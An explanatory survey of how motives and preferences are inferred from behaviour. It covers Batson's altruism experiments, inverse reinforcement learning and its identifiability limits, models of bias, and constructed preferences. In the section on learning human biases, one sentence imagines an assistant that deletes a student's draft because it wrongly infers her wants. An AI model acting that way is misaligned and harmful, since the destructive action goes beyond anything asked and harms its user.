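The two explanations predict different results only for students who felt strong pity and could easily leave. Ten of those eleven students agreed to take the shocks, compared with two of the eleven who could leave just as easily but felt little pity. The groups were small, but a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in five hundred experiments. Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern with another victim and another way of making it easy to leave.

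They also tried to break the pattern by telling students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who felt strong pity now tended to leave if they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this quite compatible with Batson's hypothesis, because a person can want to help but want more to avoid pain. That is true, but it means that this experiment could hardly have counted against the hypothesis.

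A more serious objection is that leaving the room may not end the discomfort. People who felt little pity for Elaine would soon forget her, but those who pitied her might expect to go on thinking about her all evening. If so, helping was their only way to get relief, and an egoist would also expect them to help. Stocks and colleagues (2009) tested this by varying whether people expected the victim to stay on their minds. Even when people thought they could easily forget the victim, those who felt more pity were more likely to help. Relief therefore seems a poor explanation of these results.

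### Blame, guilt, pride and sadness

People who help can gain things besides relief. *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, 1997) lists the selfish motives that Batson and his collaborators had tried to rule out by then: to avoid disapproval, guilt, shame or sadness, and to share in the victim's joy.

To test for fear of disapproval as a motive, the researchers asked students to read notes from a lonely newcomer called Janet and then gave them a chance to befriend her. Some students knew that Janet and the experimenter would find out if they refused. Others replied in sealed envelopes and believed that nobody else had read the notes and that Janet would never learn they had been asked. Students who had tried to imagine Janet's feelings offered her more time than those who had not, whether or not anyone would know, although being observed can change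 how much people give in other situations.

Guilt is harder to remove, because a person can still feel it after leaving. Batson and colleagues (1988) gave some people an excuse for refusing to help by showing them that most people asked earlier had refused. An excuse should matter a good deal to someone who helps only to avoid feeling guilty. People who felt little pity used the excuse, but most of those who felt strong pity helped anyway. The same set of studies tested whether people help in order to feel proud of themselves. Some participants learned that the victim's trouble had ended before they could do anything about it. This should have disappointed anyone who wanted to feel proud, but those who felt pity were about as pleased as if they had ended the trouble themselves.

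Robert Cialdini proposed that people who pity someone also feel sad, and help in order to cheer themselves up. In 1987 he and his colleagues gave people a harmless pill and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while, whatever they did. These people helped less, even though they had been encouraged to feel pity. In another experiment, an unexpected payment or compliment also reduced helping, presumably because it had already cheered people up.

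This was the best evidence so far for a selfish explanation. But the pill and the payment may also have distracted people from the victim. David Schroeder and colleagues (1988) used a similar pill and found that people who felt strong pity still tended to help more. Batson and colleagues (1989) promised some people a film that would soon cheer them up whatever they decided. These people no longer needed to help to improve their mood, but pity made them help just as much. Sadness may have contributed to the helping in Cialdini's experiments without fully explaining it in the others.

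A person might also help in order to enjoy seeing the victim recover. Batson and colleagues tested this in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). They gave people a chance to help a young woman, and told some that they would hear how she got on and others that they would not. Those who felt strong pity were willing to help even if they would never hear. In two further experiments, people learned how likely it was that someone in need had improved, then chose whether to hear more news of that person. If those who felt pity had wanted to share the joy of recovery, they should have been keenest to hear more when improvement was most likely, but they weren't.

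### Helping someone who feels like oneself

By 1997 Cialdini and his colleagues conceded that altruism appeared "to have won the war in important respects". They then proposed a new kind of explanation, in which we begin to see something of ourselves in another person when we take their point of view, so that in helping them we are partly helping ourselves.

In one of three studies, Cialdini and colleagues asked 90 students to imagine that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative had just been evicted. The students chose how much help they would offer, with options ranging from none to a place to stay and including driving the person around to look at flats. They also rated their pity, sadness and distress. The researchers measured what they called *oneness* by asking students to pick one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to represent the relationship,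 and to say how far they would use the word "we" to describe it. Students who felt more pity offered more help. But among students who felt equally at one with the person, those with more pity did not offer significantly more help.

Students who would take in a brother are likely to say "we" about him, but this doesn't tell us why they would take him in. It also isn't clear that helping from a sense of oneness is selfish. A man of thirty who pays into a pension is looking after himself because he will be the one who spends it at seventy, whereas a man who lends his brother the sofa knows that somebody else will sleep on it. As the philosopher Joshua May points out, anyone who literally believed that he was living in two bodies would be deluded. Cialdini and colleagues don't claim that people believe this, only that their ideas of themselves and of others overlap. But if a man cares about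 his brother because he thinks of him as part of who he is, he still cares about his brother, and the sense of oneness helps explain why.

Cialdini and colleagues also appeal to evolution, arguing that we feel closest to people who are likely to share our genes, and that by helping them we help those genes survive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William James answered this sort of argument by pointing out that a steamship burns coal all the way across the ocean, but burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. In the same way, natural selection may explain why a mother loves her child even though spreading her genes is no part of what she wants.

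Batson and colleagues replied in the same year with two experiments that avoided what they saw as faults in Cialdini's methods, and pity again made people more likely to help. Many of these experiments were small, but McAuliffe and colleagues (2018), who had announced in advance how they would analyse their results, found a clear link between pity and helping among 680 people online. Their finding confirms only that people who feel pity help more, which egoists already accepted.

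### Weighing several motives at once

Cialdini and colleagues also objected to Batson's whole strategy, which was to rule out disapproval in one situation, guilt in another and sadness in a third. They argued that people might have helped Janet to avoid guilt and helped someone else to cheer themselves up, and that no experiment on a single motive would have revealed this, so researchers should consider several motives together.

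In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) separate the motives behind choices about money. In an ordinary dictator game the total is fixed, so a person who gives a dollar makes the stranger richer and narrows the gap between them. We can't tell which the person wanted. Stanley and colleagues instead asked people to choose between two pairs of payoffs, such as 4 for themselves and 1 for the other player, or 3 each. They drew each payoff at random from the numbers 1 to 5, which allows 625 different choices.

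They describe a person by the weights he gives to different features of a result. If *x* is his own payoff and *y* the other player's, one version of their formula is

U = a·xᵍ + b·yᵍ − e·max(y − x, 0)ᵍ − h·max(x − y, 0)ᵍ.

Here *a* is his concern for his own payoff and *b* his concern for the other player's. The weight *e* measures how much he dislikes being behind, which they call envy, and *h* how much he dislikes being ahead, which they call guilt. The exponent *g* allows large amounts to matter more or less than in proportion to their size. The person is more likely to choose the option with the higher score, but not certain to:

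P(A) = e^(U(A)/τ) ÷ (e^(U(A)/τ) + e^(U(B)/τ)),

where the *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and a larger τ means more erratic choices.

Suppose one man is generous (a = 1, b = 0.6) and another merely dislikes being ahead (a = 1, h = 0.6). Their other weights are 0, and g and τ are 1. Both men prefer 3 each to 4 for themselves and 1 for the other player. They differ when the choice is between 3 each and 2 for themselves and 5 for the other player. The generous man scores these options at 4.8 and 5, and takes the unequal one about 55 per cent of the time. The other man scores them at 3 and 2, and takes the unequal one about 27 per cent of the time. If an observer thought a player was equally likely to be either man, seeing him take 2 and leave 5 would raise the odds that he was the generous one to about two to one. Stanley and colleagues repeat this kind of calculation after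 every choice, for a whole range of possible weights.

They tested the method on 945 pairs of computer programs, in which one program chose and the other estimated its weights. After 24 choices, the estimates of the weight the choosers gave the other player correlated at 0.89 with the true values, and at about 0.8 when the choices were most erratic. They then compared 526 formulas to find which best fitted the choices of real people. Most people gave some weight to a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much to their own. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, although the people predicting their choices expected the opposite.

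This is a much finer description than "selfish" or "kind", but it depends on strong assumptions. The method was tested on choices made by programs that followed the kind of formula it is designed to fit, so the test shows only that the method works if people follow such a formula too. If we double all of a person's weights and also double τ, he makes the same choices, so the choices can establish only the proportions between the weights. Stanley and colleagues also assume that people care only about who ends up with what, deliberately setting aside reputation, self-image and social norms. If someone gives because he likes to think of himself as generous, the formula will count this as concern for the other player.

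The method also cannot show whether such concern is an ultimate end. Hobbes would have a positive *b* if poor people's suffering pained him, and so would a man who wanted them to be better off for their own sake. Batson tested that difference directly by varying whether people had another way to ease their own feelings.

### The motives still on the list

Batson accepted altruism because no known selfish explanation, or combination of them, seemed to fit all his results. He defended this conclusion with Sherlock Holmes's rule that when you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth. This reasoning is reliable only if he considered every possible explanation.

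Stich and Doris, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry with two colleagues, point out that nobody has systematically investigated one possible motive for helping, the fear of punishment by God. Many people believe that God sees what they do and may punish them for refusing to help. They would not expect the sealed envelopes in the experiment with Janet to hide anything from God. If they also believe that God is especially displeased when they ignore someone they pity, egoism can explain why they helped in private.

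Some of the other possible explanations don't involve selfishness. A person may have an ultimate desire to follow his society's rules, which often require him to help, and this would make him neither an egoist nor an altruist. He may also help out of habit, because people rewarded him for it as a child, without thinking about what he will achieve. The Encyclopedia concludes that Batson hasn't proved that altruism exists, but suggests that he may have done more to advance the question in four decades than philosophers had done in two thousand years with arguments and anecdotes.

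That verdict seems fair. Nobody can list everything a person might want, and some planner will reconcile any want with any conduct, so even a perfect set of experiments would rely on the assumption that people tend to choose what suits their ends. But an experiment can rule out one named motive as the explanation of what people did in one kind of situation. This is still very useful, because anyone who now says that people help only for their own benefit must, unlike Hobbes, name a benefit that helpers can't get by leaving, and that still attracts them when nobody is watching and they have a good excuse to refuse.

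A researcher could use the same method in the street, first comparing men who meet a beggar alone with men who have a colleague beside them. To test for guilt, the researcher could then offer some of the men an excuse for not giving, such as a sign saying that a nearby shelter has free meals. But the sign would also give a man who cared about the beggar a reason to keep his money, so the researcher would need a better excuse.

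## How far choices fix wants once rationality is assumed

Suppose people choose sensibly, so that nobody who orders coffee every day is secretly trying to avoid it. Even then, we may not be able to work out exactly what a person wants, however long we watch him. He may do something for its own sake or for what it leads to, and his choices depend only on how much he wants it for both reasons combined.

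Economists and computer scientists came to this problem separately. In the 1980s, economists began to model *dynamic discrete choice*, in which people repeatedly choose between a few options and consider how each choice will affect their later ones. More than a decade later, computer scientists began to work on *inverse reinforcement learning*, the computation of a reward function from observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and shows that they arrived at almost the same mathematics.

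Economists infer what people want from their choices because they hope to predict what people would do under a policy nobody has tried. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, for example, inferred what Danish car owners want from their behaviour under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. They then predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off. Computer scientists usually make such inferences to get a machine to do something people do well, such as driving, when nobody can write down exactly what doing it well involves. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, therefore calls economics an "inference culture" and reinforcement learning a "control culture".

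### What we can learn from the odds

In both fields, the value of an act *a* in a situation *s* has two parts:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β × E[V(s′)].

The first part, r(s,a), is the reward the person gets immediately. The second is the value of the next situation, s′, if he keeps choosing sensibly, averaged over the situations the act might lead to. The discount factor β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures his patience. If β is 0.5, a pleasure in the next period counts half as much as the same pleasure now.

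The probability that he chooses the act is then

π(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a)/σ) ÷ Σ e^(Q(s,b)/σ),

where the sum runs over every act *b* open to him. This is the rule that Stanley and colleagues used for choices about money, and σ, like their τ, measures how erratic he is.

Researchers disagree about why he is erratic. Economists assume that he always does what he likes best but knows something we don't, for example that he is in the mood for a drive. Some computer scientists treat his less likely choices as mistakes. Others derive the rule by assuming that he values variety in his own conduct, though Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should. All three explanations fit the same percentages, so we can't tell from them whether he ever made a mistake.

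If we set σ to 1, divide one probability by another and take the logarithm, we get

log(π(a|s) ÷ π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

Suppose a man takes road A 73 per cent of the time and road B 27 per cent. The odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so road A is worth 1 more to him than road B. If he had always taken road A, we would know only that he preferred it, not by how much. But even his occasional trips along road B tell us only the difference, so the roads might be worth 1 and 0 to him, or 101 and 100.

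We also don't know how much of the difference comes from the roads themselves and how much from where they lead. If there are *n* situations with *k* possible acts in each, a reward function contains n × k numbers. The probabilities of the acts in each situation add up to 1, so we observe only n × (k − 1) independent probabilities. That leaves *n* numbers unknown, one for each situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that we can freely choose the value each situation has for the man, and exactly one reward function will give the situations those values and also produce his behaviour.

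Rawat and Rust write the whole family of equally good reward functions as

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β × E[h(s′)] − h(s),

for any function *h* that gives each situation a number. In words, we can add any amount to an act for where it leads, provided that we take the same amount off whatever the person does when he gets there. The two changes cancel out.

We can always construct one especially unhelpful member of the family by setting the reward for each act to the logarithm of the probability that the person does it. On this account he never needs to look ahead, and he wants to do each thing just as much as he tends to do it. The account fits his behaviour perfectly and makes him perfectly rational, but we learn nothing new from it. Economists call this a failure of *identification*, meaning that no amount of this kind of data could single out one explanation.

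### Two men at a fork

Suppose road A leads to the seaside and road B to a market town, and anyone who takes either road stays where it ends. One man enjoys the drive along road A, which is worth 1 to him, and doesn't care where he lives. Another doesn't care which road he takes but enjoys being at the seaside, which is worth 1 to him in every period after the trip. Neither cares about anything else, and β is 0.5 for both.

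The first man values taking road A at 1. The second gets nothing from the drive, but he looks forward to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which also adds up to 1. Both value road B at 0, so each has a 73 per cent chance of taking road A. (In the formula for the family, *h* is −2 at the seaside and 0 everywhere else.) Watching a thousand men of each kind would only make us more certain of the 73 per cent.

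Now suppose that someone swaps where the roads lead.

| | Chance of taking road A when it leads to the seaside | Chance of taking road A when it leads to the town |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys road A | 73% | 73% |
| Enjoys the seaside | 73% | 27% |

The first man still takes road A, but the second now usually takes road B. Varying the circumstances can distinguish motives that look the same however often a choice is repeated under the same conditions. Batson relied on the same principle when he let some of the students watching Elaine leave the room.

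Most people probably care about both the drive and the destination, and we can work out how much they care about each. Let *x* be how much more a man enjoys road A than road B, and *y* how much more he enjoys a period at the seaside than one in the town. The logarithm of his odds of taking road A is *x* + *y* before the swap and *x* − *y* after it. If he takes road A 73 per cent of the time before and 45 per cent after, the two logarithms are about 1 and −0.2, so *x* is 0.4 and *y* is 0.6.

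### What a second environment settles

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose we observe one person in two environments, or two people who want the same things in different environments. If the environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits the behavior in both, apart from a constant added to every reward. The environments differ enough when any other change to the rewards would alter behavior in at least one of them.

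The fork doesn't quite meet this condition. We learned how the man compares the roads with each other and the places with each other. To learn whether he likes travelling more than arriving, we would also have to give him the option of staying at the fork, which he never had.

A difference in patience can also help tell the two men's wants apart. If β were 0.8, the man who likes the seaside would value road A at 4 and take it 98 per cent of the time, but the man who likes the drive would still take it 73 per cent of the time. In practice, it would be hard to find two people who differ in patience but want exactly the same things.

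Under the theorem, there may be no reward function that fits both environments. This is useful because finding no fit would show that one of our assumptions is false. Perhaps the man's tastes changed when he moved, or he doesn't follow the choice rule.

The unknown constant doesn't affect any prediction, but it limits what we can learn about the person. A man who got 10 fewer units of utility from everything he could do would make the same choices as before. We could therefore know all his preferences without knowing whether he found his life delightful or barely tolerable.

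Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an experimenter who can arrange the environments at will, for example by moving the walls of a maze, needs only a few of them. When the choice is limited, they recommend next picking whichever environment will reveal the most. Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact mathematical test of whether a given pair of environments is enough.

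Passing such a test may still not be enough in practice. Suppose that instead of swapping the roads, we made each one lead to the other's usual destination one time in ten. The logarithm of the man's odds would change from x + y to x + 0.8y. To find *y*, we would have to multiply the change by 5, which would also multiply any error in it by 5. Cao and colleagues warn about this because we can only estimate how often people do things. An observer who relies on small natural variations in people's circumstances may therefore need a lot of data.

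### Anchors and known beliefs

Economists can rarely swap the roads, so they usually add assumptions instead. One is that people have correct beliefs about the results of their acts, which lets economists estimate those beliefs from what happened. They often assume a value for β as well. They may then choose an *anchor action* in each situation, an act whose reward they take as known, and measure the rewards of other acts against it.

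Peter Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, studied people who read fiction in paid instalments. A reader may pay for a dull chapter because he hopes the next will be better, so researchers can't tell from his payments alone how much he enjoyed each one. They needed a baseline, so they assumed that a reader who gives up on the story gets 0 from it afterwards. This let them separate his enjoyment of a chapter from his hopes for the rest, and they concluded that publishers should charge for the gripping chapters and give away the weak ones.

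That anchor seems reasonable, but a bad one can mislead us without making the fit any worse. Suppose an economist studying the fork assumed that road B, life in the town and life at the seaside were all worth 0. The economist would conclude that both men enjoyed driving along road A. That conclusion would fit everything they had done but be wrong about one of them, and nobody would notice the mistake until the roads changed.

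Computer scientists have made the opposite assumption. Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) wanted to learn rewards that stayed useful in new circumstances. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs. A program that had learned to imitate successful walking failed completely, but one that had learned a reward function learned to crawl. But their mathematical guarantee holds only if the outcome of every act is certain and the reward depends only on the situation, not on the act. At our fork, the second condition would mean that nobody prefers one road for its own sake, so both men must love the seaside.

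Some predictions don't depend on which assumption is right. Suppose the council puts a toll on road A that lowers its value to each man by 0.5. Both now value the road at 0.5 and take it 62 per cent of the time. We can predict this without knowing which man is which, because every reward function in the family changes by the same known amount and the roads still lead to the same places. But if fog spoiled half the pleasure of driving along road A, the first man would take it 62 per cent of the time and the second would take it as often as before. We would need to know why each man took the road to predict that.

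Rawat and Rust cite recent work by Lars van der Laan and colleagues and by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues on which predictions are safe in this way. They also report some successful tests. For instance, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) fitted a model to the untreated people in a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treatment had changed the others' behaviour. This is good evidence that the model's assumptions were close enough for that purpose.

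### Routes on Google Maps

The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning had the narrower aim of suggesting routes that drivers would choose. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) trained a program on 110 million trips. They compared it with a method that picked the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A suggestion counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly.

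For cars worldwide, the share of correct suggestions rose from about 43 to 50 per cent, an improvement of about 16 per cent. For mopeds and scooters, in a smaller set of cities, the improvement was about 24 per cent. These are large gains on a demanding measure, although half the drivers still took a different route from the one suggested.

The program could succeed without finding the one true reward function. Suppose we give every place on the map a number, then add that number to the reward for arriving there and subtract it from the reward for leaving. Over a whole journey, everything cancels except the numbers for the start and the destination. Every route between the same two places changes by the same amount, so the best route is still the best. (The study did not discount later parts of a journey, which would complicate the sum.)

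We should therefore be careful about treating the program's rewards as a measure of what drivers like. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, though nobody ever closed it. The older method steered drivers away from the road. The new program learned to give the gated stretch a large bonus, which improved its suggestions. The bonus only corrected the map's mistake, and did not mean that drivers particularly liked the gate.

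The trips also came from people navigating with the app. Some of them probably took a road because the app told them to, in which case the program was partly learning from the app's earlier advice. Barnes and colleagues accept that some of the rewards the program learns won't reflect what users want. This matters little to a driver who only wants to get home, but more to a city planner who wants to know how much people would give up for a quieter road.

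### Doughnuts and deadlines

All these results assume that people follow the choice rule, but nobody follows it exactly. Rawat and Rust point out that a computer program can beat every human at chess, so people are evidently not perfect optimisers. If we assumed they were, we would have to conclude that a beginner who leaves his queen unprotected wants to lose it.

Random slips are easy to allow for because σ measures how common they are. It is harder to allow for regular mistakes, such as forgetting an umbrella every wet morning.

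In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe a program that allows for false beliefs and temptation. To represent temptation, they divide a reward that is *d* periods away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures how strongly the person discounts the future. If *k* is 1 and a period is a day, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55 dollars now, so the person takes 100 dollars today instead. But he prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30, because they are worth about 3.4 and 3.2 dollars now. When the thirtieth day comes, he will change his mind and take the 100 dollars.

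Someone like this may set out for a vegetarian café, pass a doughnut shop on the way and go in. If she can foresee the temptation, she may take a longer route that avoids the shop. The detour is good evidence that she prefers the café, because someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have no reason to make it. In one test, the program was given data on a person who went to a doughnut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. It still calculated a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café. A program that did not account for temptation would have inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as a random slip.

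When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54 per cent also thought she preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to tell us much. The program also defines her preference as whatever she would choose if neither meal were nearer in time. Watson might say that she wants the doughnut but values the meal at the café. That is a plausible description of someone who goes out of her way to avoid a shop, but Evans and colleagues built it into the program as an assumption.

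When we infer what people want from what they do, allowing for the wrong kind of mistake may be worse than allowing for none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline after several late nights because she underestimated the work. A program that allowed only for mistakes caused by temptation might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant that relied on this inference might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

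### Learning the mistakes from the data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's mistakes instead of relying on a researcher's guess about them. They used twelve simulated agents that moved around a grid with rewards in some squares. Some agents were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and half of the twelve also moved somewhat at random. Because the researchers knew what each agent wanted, they could measure how much of the greatest possible reward someone would collect by relying on the program's conclusions.

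| How the program treated the agents | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that they were perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assumed that they were rational apart from random slips | 80% |
| Learned their mistakes from other tasks where it knew what they wanted | 90% |
| Learned their mistakes and wants together, starting from near-perfect rationality | 86% |
| The same, without that starting point | 3% |

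Learning the agents' mistakes helped the program only when it was also given some of their wants or started from the assumption that they were nearly rational. Without either, it learned almost nothing about what they wanted, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Yet this last program was the best at predicting what the agents would do. When the researchers moved the walls of the grid, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of a perfectly rational agent's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from near-perfect rationality. So we can't judge how well a program has inferred people's wants by how well it predicts their behaviour, even in new circumstances.

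The programs in the table all used a neural network to approximate the agents' planning. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact calculation that assumed the agents were rational. For agents with regular biases and no random slips, it recovered between 87 and 99 per cent of the possible reward, more than the programs that learned the biases. But it recovered only 9 per cent for an agent whose only fault was moving somewhat at random, presumably because it treated every slip as deliberate. On these simple tasks, the biases did less damage than the noise. We can't conclude the same about people, whose biases and lives are more complicated.

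A bias can even make someone's wants easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards of different sizes near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward he prefers, so his behavior doesn't show us his preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward he wants more, but we can infer his preference from this only if we know that he is over-optimistic.

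### Which errors are harmless

No model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right, as *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) acknowledges. We therefore need to know which errors we can live with. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise definition. Let *f* be the rule that a program assumes people follow to get from wants to behaviour, and *g* the rule they really follow. Apart from some technical conditions, the program can tolerate the error if

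f(R₁) = g(R₂) only when R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

So if people who want R₂ behave in a way that leads the program to infer R₁, the two must be equivalent for our purposes. For example, we might call reward functions equivalent if they rank every possible policy in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that the program can tolerate an error only if people behave exactly as people with equivalent wants would under the program's own rule.

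The man at the fork who cared about both the drive and the destination had an *x* of 0.4 and a *y* of 0.6. Suppose the program overestimates how erratic he is and sets σ to 2 instead of 1. It will infer 0.8 and 1.2, twice the true values, but it will still correctly infer that he cares more about a period at the seaside than about the drive.

Suppose the program gets σ right but overestimates his patience, using a β of 0.8 instead of 0.5. It will infer an *x* of 0.4 and a *y* of only 0.15, because a patient man who liked the seaside that little would make the same choices. An assistant using these values to offer him either one drive along road A or one day at the seaside would choose the wrong treat. Nothing he did before or after the swap would reveal the error, since the program's account fits both perfectly.

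Misjudging what people believe can be just as misleading. Rawat and Rust report a 2025 study by Axel Anderson and colleagues of where professional tennis players direct their serves. The players could have won more often by serving differently. If we assumed that they knew this, we would have to infer that they wanted something besides winning. Anderson and colleagues instead assumed that the players wanted to win, worked out what they must have believed about each kind of serve, and concluded that those beliefs were distorted. Another 2025 study traced poor choices in laboratory experiments to mistaken beliefs. But in tennis we already have a good idea of what the players want. Rawat and Rust find that researchers have so far done little to infer the wants of people who are only roughly rational, or to tell whether such people choose badly because they can't work out what is best or because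 they believe something false.

Asking people which of two things they prefer doesn't avoid these problems, because we still need a model of how they arrive at their answers. Companies that train AI systems ask such questions on a large scale, and the usual model is that people add up the rewards in each of two clips and tend to prefer the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared this with a model in which people prefer the clip with the better decisions, and found that the second model predicted people's answers better. In one of their illustrations, a car in one clip is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while a car in the other escapes a crash with only a scrape. Most of us would prefer the second clip. A program that assumed we were adding up the rewards in each clip would wrongly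 infer that we prefer scraping a wall to not touching it.

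## Whether settled values lie beneath inconsistent choices

Every method of inferring what people want assumes that they want something definite. In *Behavior2Value*, for example, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a program to infer shoppers' values from the records of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. For each of 5,440 purchases, they looked at the shopper's actions on the site during the day before buying, 341 on average, and labelled the purchase with values such as convenience or trust in a brand. They know that the same act can have different motives, and they allow the program to answer that the evidence is too weak. But they define values as stable, and one day's shopping can't show that anything is stable. They also tested the program against the judgement of three psychologists, without asking the shoppers, so they couldn't have noticed a shopper who had no settled values.

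Some psychologists think people often have no preference until someone asks them for one, and then put one together from whatever the situation brings to mind. They call the result a *constructed preference*.

### Who saves depends on the form

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a large American company that, in April 1998, began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they asked to stay out. Earlier recruits had to fill in a form to join, and 49 per cent of those hired in the year before the change were saving. Among those enrolled automatically, 86 per cent were saving after a similar time in the job. The economic terms of the plan were the same for both groups.

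A *default* is the option people get if they do nothing. Most of the later recruits who saved also kept the contribution rate and investment fund the company had picked for them, a combination few earlier recruits had chosen.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 37 in every 100 workers would save under the new default but not under the old one. An observer who saw these workers only under the old default would conclude that they preferred to spend the money now, and one who saw them only under the new default would conclude the opposite. Filling in a form takes some effort, but surely not enough to deter someone with a definite preference when years of saving are at stake. It is therefore unclear what these workers want.

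### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

The classic evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambling experiments. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The students said which bet they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it.

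Someone with a settled value for each bet should ask a higher price for the one he chose. But every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the 173 students asked a higher price for the riskier one. The table covers all their choices.

| | Asked more for the safer bet | Asked more for the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

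Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could explain this. Suppose that a proportion *p* of the students' true preferences are for the safer bet, and that students sometimes report the opposite of what they prefer, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. If *a* and *b* are the proportions in the top row of the table and *c* and *d* those in the bottom row, then

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) ÷ ((a + d) − (b + c)).

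The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when *p* is ½. So settled preferences and random slips of this kind can't produce the results in the table.

In a further experiment, fourteen men played the bets for real money. They saw each pair three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave their final ones. Eleven of them still reversed at least once. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose a near-certain 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 points all three times. Yet his final price was 400 for the bet he chose and 550 for the one he turned down. A trader could have sold him the riskier bet for 550 points, exchanged it for the safer one he preferred, and bought that back for 400. The student would have lost 150 points and ended with no bet, and the trader could have started again. When the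 experimenters pointed out such inconsistencies, six of the eleven men they interviewed soon changed an answer. Three changed only after hearing about this cycle of trades, and two refused to change anything.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds. When people choose between bets, they can compare the odds directly. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) also concludes that people give more weight to the prize when pricing bets than when choosing between them.

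The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) tried to eliminate the reversals. They designed experiments to rule out every explanation they could think of that would leave economic theory intact, including the possibility that the students had distrusted the experimenters for being psychologists. Among people who chose the safer bet, about 56 per cent asked a higher price for the riskier one when nothing depended on their answers, and about 70 per cent did when real money was at stake. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among experienced gamblers at a Las Vegas casino.

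### What is a keyboard worth?

An arbitrary number can influence how much people will pay even for ordinary goods, which are more familiar than bets. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec describe the experiment with social security numbers that Armstrong and Mindermann mention. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of these answers led to real purchases. The fifth of the students with the lowest numbers would pay an average of $16 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the highest would pay $56. For the other products, the top group would pay between two and just over three times as much as the bottom group.

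The students were much more consistent about which things were worth more. Over 95 per cent of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues explain this with the example of a woman who might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If her number is 25 and she happens to say she would pay $25, she will then value the ordinary wine at $25 or more and a better one higher still. Her later answers fit her first one, so she could pass an economist's test of consistency although her first answer was largely an accident. But the students' ranking of the keyboard and the trackball didn't depend on their numbers, so either they really did prefer the keyboard or they knew which one shops charge more for.

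Ariely and colleagues asked 132 people to price an unpleasant noise, which has no market price they could refer to. They played each person a high-pitched scream for thirty seconds, then asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then said how much they would want to be paid to hear it again. The first group wanted about 40 cents on average and the second about 60, although both had just heard the noise. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2006), the same researchers point out that if people don't reliably know what they like, we can't assume that they gain from the trades they agree to.

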